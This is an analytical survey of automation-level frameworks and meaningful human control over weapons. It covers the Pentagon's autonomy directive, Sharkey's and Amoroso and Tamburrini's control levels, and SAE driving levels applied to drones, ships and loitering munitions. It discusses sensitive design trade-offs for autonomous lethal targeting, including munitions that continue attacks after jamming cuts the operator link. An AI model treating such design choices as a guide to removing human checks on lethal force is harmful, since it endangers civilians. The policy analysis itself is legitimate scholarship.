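The board's report and the coactive literature are also partly the work of the same small group, so their agreement adds little to the evidence. David Woods, a member of the board's task force, had spent a decade criticizing the practice of dividing work between people and machines. In their 2002 article "MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?", he and Sidney Dekker mocked Fitts's lists of what people and machines each do better. In 2013 Woods wrote an article with Johnson, Bradshaw and Robert Hoffman on the "deadly myths" of autonomous systems, one of which was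 that levels give roadmaps a scientific grounding.

### The exchange of 2018

The fullest debate took place in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. Kaber, who had built and tested level taxonomies with Endsley since the 1990s, wrote the opening paper, and other specialists replied. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he discussed complaints that some levels should never be used, that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, and that they address the wrong design question.

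Kaber conceded that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results, but he wanted to keep the levels because they were convenient and designers had nothing better. He proposed describing each level in more detail, including its likely effects on the people using it.

The sharpest reply came from Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They study control rooms in nuclear plants and doubted that laboratory results from students applied there. They selected the four of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis that did not use students, and added one of their own with licensed nuclear operators. The table gives Kendall's tau, where a positive value again means the measure rose with automation.

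| Participants | Routine performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel outside their specialty | −0.82 | 0 |
| Active-duty personnel, futuristic scenarios | 0 | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | +1 | Not measured |
| Nuclear plant operators | 0 | +1 |

The pattern seen in students, whose routine work improved and awareness declined as automation increased, does not appear. Only the study of controllers measured how well people took over after a breakdown, and it found no relation to the level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that there was little evidence for predicting the effects of levels of automation in complex workplaces.

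Five small studies can't establish that levels have no effect, either. Experts are scarce, and with few participants this method can miss even a large effect. After Jamieson and Skraaning published the nuclear study in full in 2020, Wickens and others criticized its low statistical power and noted that the operators had reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased. The safest conclusion is that nobody can yet predict a trained crew's performance from the level of automation.

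Jamieson and Skraaning's evidence from airlines is more relevant to the board's argument. Several airlines had written policies that ranked cockpit automation in a strict hierarchy of levels, but they learned from experience that the hierarchy did not exist. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight director (which displays steering cues) independently. An aircraft with the autopilot on and manual throttle is at neither a higher nor a lower level than one with the reverse arrangement. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. They had tried levels and had no rival theory to promote, so their judgment is more credible than that of most of the academics.

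Jamieson also attended a petroleum engineers' workshop in 2014 where a speaker asked whether anyone had found levels useful for automating drilling, and nobody said yes. This was only one group of engineers, but their work is close to Sheridan and Verplank's original subject, machinery that people operate at a distance.

Kaber argued that nothing better than levels existed. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a field can reject a faulty concept before it has a replacement. That is right about theories but less convincing for a designer who has to divide work between people and machines now, since even a crude list of options may be better than none.

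Endsley and Wickens defended levels as part of a larger model. In "Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design", Endsley recommended considering the level together with the interface and with how the person directs the machine. Her grid in *Situation awareness and the future of automation* has functions such as object recognition, guidance and targeting on one side and levels from manual to fully autonomous on the other. The level for each task can change over time. This version of levels satisfies two of the board's main demands, and Endsley had used levels in much the same way since before the board wrote its report.

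Wickens thought that the model of stages and levels had to account for sudden changes in how people respond. Christopher Miller objected that levels divide a continuous range of human-machine relationships into blocks and lose details that designers need. If people's performance does fall sharply at some point on the scale, a step there would mark a real change, but experiments have not reliably located such a point.

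Others thought that levels covered too little. In Kaber's summary, Neelam Naikar objected that levels record who does what, but designers also need to know who *could* do what, so that a crew can reorganize in an emergency. Mary Cummings, who had run the Tomahawk experiment, saw no use for levels beyond classification. John Lee wanted to map whole networks of people and machines. Almost all the critics recommended their own methods, and so did the defenders.

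Sheridan was skeptical of both camps. He wrote that a science of dividing work between people and automation might be "an unachievable objective", and that designing large systems would remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error.

In a 2019 presentation, Kaber proposed a compromise in which designers would use levels while forming a concept and then turn to other methods, including coactive design, for the details and for testing. Jamieson and Skraaning had complained that levels do not hold up beyond the conceptual stage, so the two sides disagreed less than their language suggested. Neither the critics nor the defenders in Kaber's summary argued for giving a whole system one level and planning its development from that number, the practice the board had objected to most.

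### What the Pentagon did next

In November 2012, four months after the board's report, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. It adopted the idea that autonomy belongs to functions. The directive classifies a weapon by who selects and engages targets, not by how well it flies or navigates. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or groups of targets that a person has selected. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Autonomous weapons include supervised ones, which an operator can stop.

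These categories form an ordered scale for a single function and restate the loop terms in official language. The Pentagon had accepted the board's view about functions but kept separate categories because officials need to know which weapons require an additional review. Senior civilian and military leaders must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the services field them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as the systems don't select people as targets. The exemption for supervised systems covers the roles of Phalanx and of Patriot in automatic mode.

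The directive's categories, like any grades based on who approves the shot, do not distinguish a drone that identifies launchers by itself from one that relies on an analyst. The directive allows software in a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track, identify and prioritize possible targets as long as a person decides which to engage.

The directive also requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...", but it does not list those levels. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States said there is "not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. The board had made a similar argument about the division of work. This gives program managers flexibility but leaves outside critics little to check.

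In January 2023 the Pentagon reissued the directive with nearly the same definitions. It replaced "human operator" with "operator", set up a working group to advise on reviews, added requirements based on the department's ethical principles for AI, and extended the exemption to supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The definitions were still the point of reference in 2026, when Tan published an article arguing against rewriting them.

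The change was less clear in the roadmaps. The edition for 2013 to 2038 described progress as a move from "mission execution", in which a machine carries out a preprogrammed plan, to "mission performance", in which it can depart from the plan to achieve the result. This replaced a scale of many levels with one of two, but it still described the machine rather than its collaboration with people. The edition for 2017 to 2042 came closer to what the board had wanted by making human-machine collaboration one of its four themes, alongside autonomy, interoperability and network security.

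The board itself made little further use of its framework. Its *Summer Study on Autonomy* in 2016 distinguished autonomy "at rest", such as software that plans or analyzes, from autonomy "in motion", such as robots and vehicles. It organized its recommendations around trust, faster adoption and particular missions instead of the 2012 framework's three views.

Levels returned to the Air Force, where Endsley served as chief scientist from 2013 to 2015. In the service's vision from that period, airmen and machines pass control back and forth, and the level of autonomy varies by function and changes during a mission. The Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 is closer to the practice the board criticized, because the shift toward human monitoring that Bloomberg reported again treats two ways of dividing work between people and machines as an earlier and a later stage.

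## Sharkey's levels of human control over weapons, from 2014

The Pentagon's 2012 directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment" but didn't list any. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, proposed a list of levels of human control in March 2014, at an expert meeting that the International Committee of the Red Cross held in Geneva. In 2009 he had helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics who want limits on autonomous weapons. The Red Cross printed a summary of his talk in its report on the meeting, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014).

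### The scale turned round

Sharkey kept the basic arrangements in Sheridan and Verplank's levels but described them by how much control a person keeps, rather than how much of a decision the computer takes over. He hoped this would make the chain of command easier to see and show who was accountable for an attack. As in the earlier scale, human control falls as the numbers rise, from the most at level 1 to none at level 5.

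The table shows Sharkey's verdicts from 2014 and from his 2018 guidelines, which ICRAC submitted to the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

| Level | Arrangement | Closest 1978 levels | Verdict in 2014 | Verdict in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | 1 | Acceptable | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets, and a person chooses which to attack | 2 and 3 | Acceptable | Possibly acceptable |
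| 3 | A program selects a target, and a person must approve the attack | 5 | Possibly acceptable | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto | 6 | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without a person | 7 to 10 | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

Sharkey merged the top four levels of the 1978 scale, which differ mainly in what the computer reports after it acts. That makes sense for weapons, because a report cannot reverse deaths the weapon has already caused.

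Sharkey's level 1 requires deliberation as well as a human decision, while level 1 on the 1978 scale does not require deliberation. A soldier who fires at a rustle in the bushes without thinking is at level 1 on the 1978 scale, because no computer took part, but fits none of Sharkey's levels.

Sharkey (2016), in *Staying in the loop*, described the list as a way to recast "autonomy" and "semi-autonomy" as levels of supervisory control. Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon at any of his first three levels is semi-autonomous, because a person decides which target to engage. The 2018 verdicts therefore distinguish between weapons that the Pentagon puts in a single category and exempts from extra review.

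### Fast and deliberate reasoning

Sharkey bases his verdicts on a distinction between two kinds of human reasoning. People use fast, automatic reasoning to ride a bicycle or return a tennis ball, and slow, deliberate reasoning to make decisions such as diplomatic ones. Deliberate reasoning takes attention and memory, so stress or time pressure easily disrupts it. Automatic reasoning starts first, but people can override it.

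He lists four ways in which automatic reasoning can mislead someone who supervises a weapon:

- People overlook ambiguity, so a figure who might be a legitimate target becomes one for certain.
- They invent intentions. An operator who sees men loading muckrakes onto a truck may see fighters loading rifles.
- They tend to believe what they are told and look for confirmation, which leads to automation bias when a computer suggests the target.
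- They ignore missing evidence. A man firing a rifle looks hostile until the operator looks around and sees the wolf that is hunting his goats.

At level 2, Sharkey worries that an operator who is distracted or short of time will miss an illegitimate target on the list, and that a ranked list will tempt people to take the top entry. At level 3, he expects operators to trust the computer's choice and stop looking for evidence against it. At level 4, the short time to veto makes all four habits worse. He gives the Patriot shootdowns in Iraq as an example, although the F/A-18 was shot down because an officer misunderstood the system's mode, not because he ran out of time to veto.

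His other argument against the veto is legal rather than psychological. The laws of war require soldiers to presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt. At level 3, no attack happens unless the operator approves it, but at level 4 the attack goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it, so an unsure operator who does nothing allows an attack on a possible civilian. This is the strongest part of Sharkey's case, because better training or a faster operator would not change it.

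### Five conditions for a commander

Sharkey ends with five necessary conditions for meaningful human control. A commander or operator should:

1. fully understand the target area and its context when starting a specific attack;
2. be able to notice and respond to anything that has changed since the planning, such as a target that is no longer legitimate;
3. take an active mental part in the attack;
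4. have enough time to think about the target, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what harm the attack might do, including by accident;
5. have a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

The conditions predate the 2018 verdicts: Denise Garcia read out nearly the same requirements, grouped as three, at the UN in May 2014, as part of ICRAC's *Technical statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control* (2014).

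Sharkey's conditions for meaningful human control are demanding even for weapons with no autonomy in targeting. The air strike through cloud that Ekelhof followed looks like level 1, because no program selected the target, but the pilot could neither see the compound nor call the bombs back. A gun crew that shells coordinates beyond its view has the same problem. Either much ordinary warfare falls short of meaningful human control, or an organization can satisfy some of the conditions on behalf of the person who fires. Sharkey's phrase "a commander or operator" allows the second reading only if the commander is watching the target area at the time.

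### When a person approves one proposed target

The evidence does not show that approving a single proposed target fails in all conditions. Sharkey relies on the Tomahawk study, in which students did worse when the computer's advice was wrong. But that advice was a graded shortlist of missiles, which is closer to a ranked list at level 2, a level he left as possibly acceptable.

Sharkey also became stricter about level 3, without new data to explain the change. In 2014 he thought it could be acceptable if the person had adequate time to deliberate. The psychological research he cites in the 2018 guidelines dates from 2011 or earlier.

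The time available can vary widely within level 3. An operator who gets 29 proposals a week, as in the example of the launchers on the forest roads, could spend an hour on each, while one who gets 60 an hour has a minute for each. The West Point cadets who judged a picture before they heard any advice seldom gave up a correct answer, which suggests that designers can reduce automation bias without changing the level. On this evidence, Sharkey's 2014 verdict was the better one, provided that the operator has good information as well as time.

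One practical argument for the stricter rule is that armies under pressure tend to cut the time for each decision, and an outsider can check whether a person approves each shot more easily than whether that person had time to think. But a ban on level 3 would be easy to evade. A developer could add a second, implausible target to every proposal, and the operator would then nominally be choosing from a list, as at level 2.

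### Defenses against missiles

A ship's crew with only seconds to stop a missile cannot meet Sharkey's condition about time to deliberate. In a footnote to his 2014 summary in *Autonomous weapon systems*, he allowed that some defenses may be acceptable anyway. He called them weapons that "Sense and React to Military Objects" and gave as examples Phalanx, C-RAM and Mantis, a German gun system that protects bases from shells and rockets. ICRAC took the same position two months later. Both reasoned that these weapons repeat a small set of programmed actions against military objects, in predictable and uncluttered surroundings where the risk to civilians is very low, and that people constantly monitor them and can shut them down.

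The 2018 guidelines contain no such exception. Anyone who applied them literally would have to condemn Phalanx together with a drone that hunts people.

The arguments for an exception based on the target and the surroundings are sound. A mortar shell can't be a civilian, so the legal presumption of civilian status that makes a veto objectionable does not apply, and the people the gun protects may die while it waits for approval. The point about constant monitoring is weaker. According to *Losing control of our humanity* (2014), an article from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, systems such as Israel's Iron Dome detect, evaluate and respond within seconds, so operators can do little more than switch them on and off. If so, most of the human control lies in deciding where and when to switch the weapon on.

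Patriot in 2003 was also a defense against missiles, but it operated among many friendly aircraft and mistook one for a missile. A weapon's defensive purpose is therefore not enough to justify the exception. Both Sharkey and ICRAC urged caution about giving these systems a wider role.

### Time, information and the right to refuse

Sharkey's list ranks who selects the target and whether a person can stop the attack. It mentions time only at level 4 and never mentions information. Suppose two operators are looking for the rocket launcher:

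| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Sharkey's level | 3 | 2 |
| What the software offers | One truck | Six trucks |
| Time to decide | 20 minutes | One minute, or 10 seconds per truck |
| What the operator sees | Live video and the truck's recent route | Symbols on a map |
| If the operator refuses | Nothing happens | A superior demands an explanation |

Sharkey's list ranks operator B above operator A. He would probably reject both, since he accepts level 2 only when the person really deliberates. But operator A comes close to meeting all five of his conditions, so those conditions, which are the better test, conflict with his rejection of level 3.

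Even the conditions leave out the last row, because they require a means of aborting an attack but not that the operator have any real freedom to use it. In *Meaningful Human Control*, a briefing paper for the UN talks, Roff and Moyes (2016) made the related argument that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, with no awareness of the situation, is not in control.

Time, information and authority can vary independently, so a single ordered list is a poor way to record them. SIPRI (2020), a Swedish peace research institute that worked with the Red Cross, instead described human control in terms of who uses the weapon and with what consequences, when people exercise control, and how.

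### Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules

Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, kept Sharkey's list but dropped the idea that each level deserves a single verdict. Both belong to ICRAC, which published the first full version of their proposal in 2019, so their use of his levels is not an independent endorsement. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* begins with the purposes of human control: a person should be able to prevent a malfunction from killing civilians, someone should be answerable for a crime, and a moral agent should make decisions about people's lives.

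They changed the wording of two levels. Their level 4 covers a program that selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can override or abort. It omits the "restricted time" in Sharkey's version, so it also covers a slow weapon whose supervisor has plenty of time to intervene. Their level 5 adds that the program follows mission goals people set beforehand.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, tested several policies that apply one form of control everywhere, and rejected them all:

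- The Dutch government's approach, in which commanders exercise control at the planning stage, amounts to level 5. It may suit a known target, but not one that turns up during the mission. The Harpy NG, an Israeli munition that circles for hours in search of targets, might still be circling when civilians enter the area.
- Supervision with a veto, level 4, suits missile defenses. As attacks get faster, however, supervisors of offensive weapons would keep only an illusion of control.
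- Insisting on levels 1 and 2 for every weapon would rule out defenses that armies have long used. Horowitz and Scharre had objected in 2015 that so strict a standard ignores "the reality of warfare".

Their alternative is a set of "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the mission, where it takes place and how the weapon operates. It covers, for instance, whether the weapon attacks or defends, whether civilians are nearby, and whether it loiters, learns from data or works in a swarm. The "then" part gives the level of human control that the law would require. A rule for Phalanx might be that if a weapon only shoots down incoming shells and missiles, then a person must supervise it and be able to override it.

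By default, every weapon would need level 1 or 2. States could allow less human control only by agreeing on an exception.

| Case | Least human control allowed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any use without an agreed exception | Level 2 | Caution, as long as states disagree |
| Targets that people chose and located beforehand | Level 3 | The operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed |
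| Areas without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert | Level 3 | The operator can still check whether an enemy is wounded or surrendering |
| Defense against incoming shells and missiles | Level 4 | Approving every shot would put the defenders at serious risk |

In 2020 Amoroso and Tamburrini narrowed the exceptions. They limited level 3 to missions in which the communications link carries too little data for closer control, and level 4 to defenses that fire at objects, not people. They added Trophy, which protects tanks by shooting down anti-tank rockets, but excluded its use among large numbers of civilians.

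Level 5 stays off the list unless the space and time are so tightly limited that people clearly made the targeting decision. If a pilot fires a salvo at a particular line of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, Amoroso and Tamburrini count this as level 1, because the pilot chose the line. If a British Brimstone missile searches a designated box and picks a target there, they say the missile chose the target. They note that the Royal Air Force also had doubts. The original Brimstone, which could work only this way, did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the service asked for a version that a person could guide by laser.

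Under these rules, a drone searching for a rocket launcher near villages would have to offer its operator several candidates or leave the search to a person. It could simply ask for approval only if planners had already identified that particular launcher. These rules improve on a fixed verdict for each level because they account for the mission and surroundings, which the Defense Science Board said level scales ignore.

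The rules are imprecise. Loitering, learning from data and swarming must always count toward closer human control, but Amoroso and Tamburrini do not say whether these features outweigh an exception. A drone on the high seas that recognizes warships with a trained neural network could fall under level 3 because of its location and level 2 because of its software. "Areas without civilians" are also hard to find. Fishing boats cross the high seas, and a goat herder like the one in Sharkey's example, who shot at a wolf, could easily be in a desert.

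The exception for planned targets depends on the operator noticing a change, which will seldom happen. Amoroso and Tamburrini say that level 3 is weak protection against automation bias. An operator who has confirmed fifty unchanged targets may well confirm the fifty-first without looking properly.

To reduce this risk, they require operators to learn the limits of the software, and weapons to present their data in a form that people can understand and give reasons for their proposals. In 2019 Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledged that most deep neural networks could not meet the second requirement, and they considered weapons that fail it incompatible with meaningful control. For defenses too fast for a person to follow, they suggested a special regime, which might include a display that colors each incoming object by how closely it resembles a known projectile.

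### Critics and later versions

Mary Cummings, who ran the Tomahawk experiment, drew a different lesson from her field than Sharkey did. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, she called for "meaningful human certification" of autonomous weapons instead of meaningful human control over them. She cited the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three journalists. People chose that target and had time to check it, but they had the wrong building. The case shows that human decisions don't guarantee correct targeting, though Sharkey could reply that this one failed his condition about understanding the target area. He also doubted that anyone could test a weapon for unanticipated circumstances, a problem certification would have to address.

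Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges a more basic assumption, that a weapon is unacceptable because it lacks human understanding or compassion. Sharkey's 2014 summary in *Autonomous weapon systems* included a table of what computers and people do best, much like Fitts's list. He gave "perceiving patterns" to people, and expected target recognition software to remain unreliable in cluttered places for some time. Armies now use software to suggest targets, which makes his division of skills look dated, although widespread use does not prove that the software is reliable. Sharkey's better argument was that people may fail because their job is poorly suited to human psychology. The remedy may then be to redesign the job, and a machine would not necessarily do it better.

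Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that people exercise control before the attack through "advance control directives". They deliberate in advance and authorize what a weapon may do when events move too fast for them to decide. The doctrine statements that Aegis crews enter work in a similar way. Sharkey's list would put such a weapon at level 5, the same level as a weapon used without any deliberation. But people who write a directive are thinking about a kind of target in an imagined situation, and cannot notice if the real situation is different.

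Diplomats have moved toward Amoroso and Tamburrini's view that the right control depends on the circumstances. In April 2026 the chair of the UN expert group wrote that autonomous weapons need "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to comply with international law, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). JURIST also quotes a joint statement in which the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross call for "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation". A level 4 weapon could meet that standard if its supervisor had enough time to act, but Sharkey rejects level 4 altogether, and Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it only for defenses against incoming weapons.

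## Driving-automation levels as a model for weapons, 2014 to 2026

Amoroso and Tamburrini link the control a weapon needs to where and how an army uses it. J3016, a standard for cars, had already linked automation to place and conditions. SAE, the engineering organization that NIST's ALFUS group had joined, issued it in January 2014, and it defines six levels of driving automation. Ship certifiers and drone makers have since published similar scales, and an American air power institute used J3016 as a starting point for combat aircraft. J3016's numbered levels have spread further than its most useful idea for weapons, which is specifying the conditions in which the automation is supposed to work.

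### What J3016 grades

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2018) sorts features by how much of the driving task they perform, who takes over when they cannot continue, and whether they work only in certain conditions. It defines the driving task as steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what is there, planning maneuvers and signaling, but not deciding whether, when and where to travel.

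In the "fallback", a person or the system itself takes over and either keeps driving or brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", such as parked on the shoulder with the hazard lights on. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the designers intended a feature to work, such as place, road type, weather, time of day and speed. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour.

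| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Does not apply |
| 1 | Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional automation | System | System | A user who must respond when the system asks | Limited |
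| 4 | High automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The 2021 revision kept these six levels, as Open Road Law Blog's *SAE Updates J3016 Standard for Automated Driving Systems with More Clarity* (2021) reported.

A driving-automation level describes the feature that is switched on, not the car. The same car might have level 1 cruise control, a level 2 highway assistant, a level 3 traffic-jam feature and level 4 valet parking. The manufacturer assigns the level according to how it designed the feature, because no set of tests can conclusively establish the level. A driver who falls asleep while a level 3 feature is on is still, by definition, responsible for the fallback.

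SAE also calls its levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", so level 4 is not better than level 3. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at level 4 for decades, while a level 3 car that drives in open traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. The system does more of the work at each higher level, but it is not necessarily more sophisticated. An accurate description of any feature below level 5 therefore needs both a level and a domain, a pair that SAE calls a "usage specification". Level 5 differs from level 4 only in its domain.

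### Penney's framework for combat aircraft

Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot, works at the Mitchell Institute, the research arm of the US Air & Space Forces Association. Penney, Olsen and Deptula (2022), in *Beyond Pixie Dust*, proposed a framework for uncrewed aircraft that would fly beside crewed fighters and bombers. They liked that J3016 separates the system's work from the driver's, but they did not copy its levels directly because cars have a narrow purpose, follow marked roads and don't collaborate with one another.

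The framework grades three groups of functions separately. "Core" covers flying and navigating, "Mission" covers sensors, weapons and tactics, and "Teaming" covers work with other aircraft. Each group gets a level from 1 to 5 (low automation, partial automation, full automation, semi-autonomous, autonomous), and the three levels together form the aircraft's autonomy profile.

The main boundary lies between levels 3 and 4. In one example, a drone flies to one side of an enemy aircraft to turn in behind it. If the enemy turns toward it, a level 3 drone has no rule for the new angle and "goes stupid", flying straight on. A level 4 drone starts its turn early or switches to another tactic. A level 5 drone can also work out what to do about unexpected faults and threats, and may send the pilot a plan to approve.

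Penney and colleagues apply this to a "missile truck", a drone that carries extra missiles for a crewed fighter. They suggest at least level 3 for flying and navigating and level 2 for teaming. Level 1 could be enough for the mission, because the pilot chooses the missile, the moment and the target. The Air Force could then field a useful aircraft without waiting for full autonomy. In some cases "less autonomy is the better solution", Penney told reporters, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

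This is a sensible way to write requirements, but unlike J3016, it doesn't keep level and domain separate. In Penney's scheme, an aircraft that can operate in a wider range of conditions moves up from level 3 to level 4. A reader told that a drone navigates at level 3 still doesn't know whether it can do so in cloud, under jamming or near the ground. The table for the missile truck lists levels and development trade-offs but no operating conditions.

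The levels also depend partly on whether software follows fixed rules or adapts, which is a poor guide to who decides to attack. A mine, for example, follows one fixed rule, but nobody approves its victims. Penney and colleagues expect people to consent to every use of weapons, yet their example of a highly autonomous teammate "takes its own shots". Both can be true if the pilot consents in advance, but the level does not specify when the pilot consents or to what.

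Penney said the framework was for aircraft that are meant to return, so it does not apply to loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then destroy themselves by hitting it. These are among the weapons for which the choice of target matters most.

### Ships and commercial drones

The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) reports that people in the maritime field do not consider car levels directly transferable to vessels, and sets several ship scales side by side. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping regulator, has four degrees: a crewed ship with some automation, a remotely controlled ship with a crew aboard, a remotely controlled ship without one, and a ship that makes its own decisions. An uncrewed ship that someone steers from shore is therefore at degree 3, above a crewed ship whose autopilot does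 most of the steering.

Matching such scales by number causes errors. RoboticLab's *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy*, a teaching page, puts that remotely controlled ship in the same row as a level 3 car, although a person on shore controls the ship, while the car drives itself and a person waits to take over.

Bureau Veritas, a company that certifies ships, defines its degrees of automation using the four stages from Parasuraman and colleagues. At the middle degree, software collects and analyzes information, a person must confirm the decision, and the system then acts. At the two highest degrees, the system carries out all four stages, and the degrees differ only in how much it reports to the crew, as at the top of the 1978 scale.

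A workshop report on autonomous boats from ACT, an American partnership on coastal technology, comes closest to J3016's pairing of level and domain. It proposes five levels of autonomy and three of supervision, and recommends considering both together with the boat's surroundings. Basic autonomy may be enough in a busy harbor with close supervision, or on a reservoir with almost none.

Makers and analysts of commercial drones have followed the car levels more literally. In Drone Industry Insights' *The 5 Levels of Drone Autonomy*, a level 1 drone never controls both its speed and its direction, which closely resembles J3016's rule for cruise control. The rule fits drones badly because level 1 also includes drones that hold their position, and doing that in wind requires control of both speed and direction.

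FlightOps, a software company, puts itself at level 4 in *Levels of Autonomy in Drone Operations* and says it is working toward level 5. Makers also assign their own levels under J3016, so this is normal. But a level 4 claim needs to specify the domain, meaning the conditions in which the system can operate. Otherwise, it could describe a drone that inspects the same fenced solar farm every morning or one that delivers parcels across a city in a storm.

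### Five stages toward an autonomous strike drone

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes add-on modules for FPV drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching live video from the nose. Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025) lists the five stages of the company's plan for full autonomy. The table adds what the company had shown by 2025.

| Stage | What it means | Evidence of use |
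|---|---|---|
| 1. Terminal guidance | A person selects the target and software steers the drone into it | Reported strikes on Russian targets |
| 2. Terminal guidance for bombing | Software guides a bombing attack | A module launched in 2025 |
| 3. Target detection and engagement | Software finds targets and attacks them | Object recognition in development |
| 4. Navigation without GPS | The drone finds its way when satellite signals fail | A goal |
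| 5. Autonomous takeoff and landing | The drone needs no pilot at either end of the flight | A goal |

The reports of strikes come from *Ukrainian AI Drone Maker Reveals Game-Changing TFL-1 Autonomous Drone*, an article in the government-backed outlet United24 Media that relies heavily on the company. Ukraine's Arms Monitor's *The Fourth Law* covers the bombing module and the object recognition work. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own*, founder Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who was raising money for the product, expected "singular demos" of full autonomy by the end of the year.

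Broader evidence also points to the early stages. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI was improving particular functions, such as recognizing targets and steering the last stretch of a flight, but that systems typically did not find, select and engage targets by themselves.

The order of the stages suits an engineer or an investor. A lawyer would treat stage 3 as the most important, because software might then begin to choose whom to attack, and would care little about takeoff and landing. The label "target detection and engagement" also doesn't specify whether a person must approve the target, so drones with and without that requirement could both be at stage 3.

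Even stage 1 reduces human control. Tech Ukraine's *The Algorithm of Victory* explains that once the operator has locked on to a target, the drone continues its attack even if jamming cuts the link. If the link has failed and a civilian car pulls up beside the target in the last few seconds, the operator cannot see the car or call off the attack.

### A radar-seeking munition, by level and by domain

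Suppose an army has two loitering munitions that home in on radar signals. Each flies to an area, circles while it searches for a radar, and dives into the radar without human approval. If it finds no radar, it flies to an empty field and destroys itself.

J3016 does not fit these weapons neatly. A car's destination is outside the driving task, because the passenger chooses it. If flying is the munition's task, then choosing the radar is also outside it, and a cruise missile sent to fixed coordinates would get the same level as a munition that picks its own target. If the task includes finding and attacking a radar, both munitions are at level 4, because they do everything within a limited domain and no person stands by to take over. Their domains might be very different:

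| | Munition A | Munition B |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 4 | 4 |
| Area | 10 by 10 km | 200 by 100 km |
| Time | 30 minutes | 6 hours |
| Emitter | One type of missile-guidance radar | Any radar in a broad frequency band |

Suppose the region has one working civilian radar, at an airport, a port or a weather station, for every 1,000 square kilometers. Munition B's area would contain about 20 of them, and it could attack any whose signal fell within its band. Munition A's area would contain 0.1 on average, and its software would ignore any it found unless it misidentified the signal. Time also matters, because mobile radars and ships may arrive after launch. Multiplying area by time gives 50 square-kilometer-hours for A and 120,000 for B, a factor of 2,400.

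The domain defines what each munition may hit far more fully than the level does, but still incompletely. A missile-guidance radar parked beside a clinic meets all three of munition A's conditions, because a limit on emitter type does not cover the people nearby.

The level also shows that nobody will check the target after launch. If a munition with B's domain sent its operator a picture and waited for approval, it would have a lower level, and the operator might notice a runway beside the radar. The level therefore shows whether a person has a chance to catch the mistakes that are possible in the munition's domain.

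### Where the comparison with cars fails

Rain may confuse a car by chance, but an enemy can study a weapon's weaknesses and exploit them. An enemy can switch off a radar, set out a decoy that copies its signal, or move the radar into a town. Jamming satellite navigation could make a munition misjudge whether it is still inside its area. Under J3016, a level 3 feature should detect that it is about to leave its domain, ask the person for help, and keep driving for at least several seconds while they respond. A munition under jamming may not detect that it has left its area, and may have no link for requesting help.

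Designers can deal with some of this by including the munition's own uncertainty in the domain, so that it might attack only while its estimated position error is below 200 meters. That would make it safer but also easier to defeat, since the enemy could protect a radar by jamming. The Fourth Law, by contrast, markets its guidance module as a way to continue the attack when the link fails.

The safe stop applies only partly to weapons. A car can usually slow down when its system is uncertain, which also gives its user more time. A circling munition can break off its attack if there is somewhere harmless for it to fall, but in the last second of a dive it may be too late to steer away. For a ship's Phalanx gun, holding fire is not a minimal risk condition if a missile is about to hit the ship.

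J3016's definition of level 4 would also allow some bad weapon designs. A level 4 car may delay a user's request to switch the system off, and its makers may prevent people from taking over at all, because a startled passenger could cause a crash. In a weapon, the same rule could justify delaying an operator's order to abort, but Sharkey's conditions for human control require a quick way to suspend or abort the attack.

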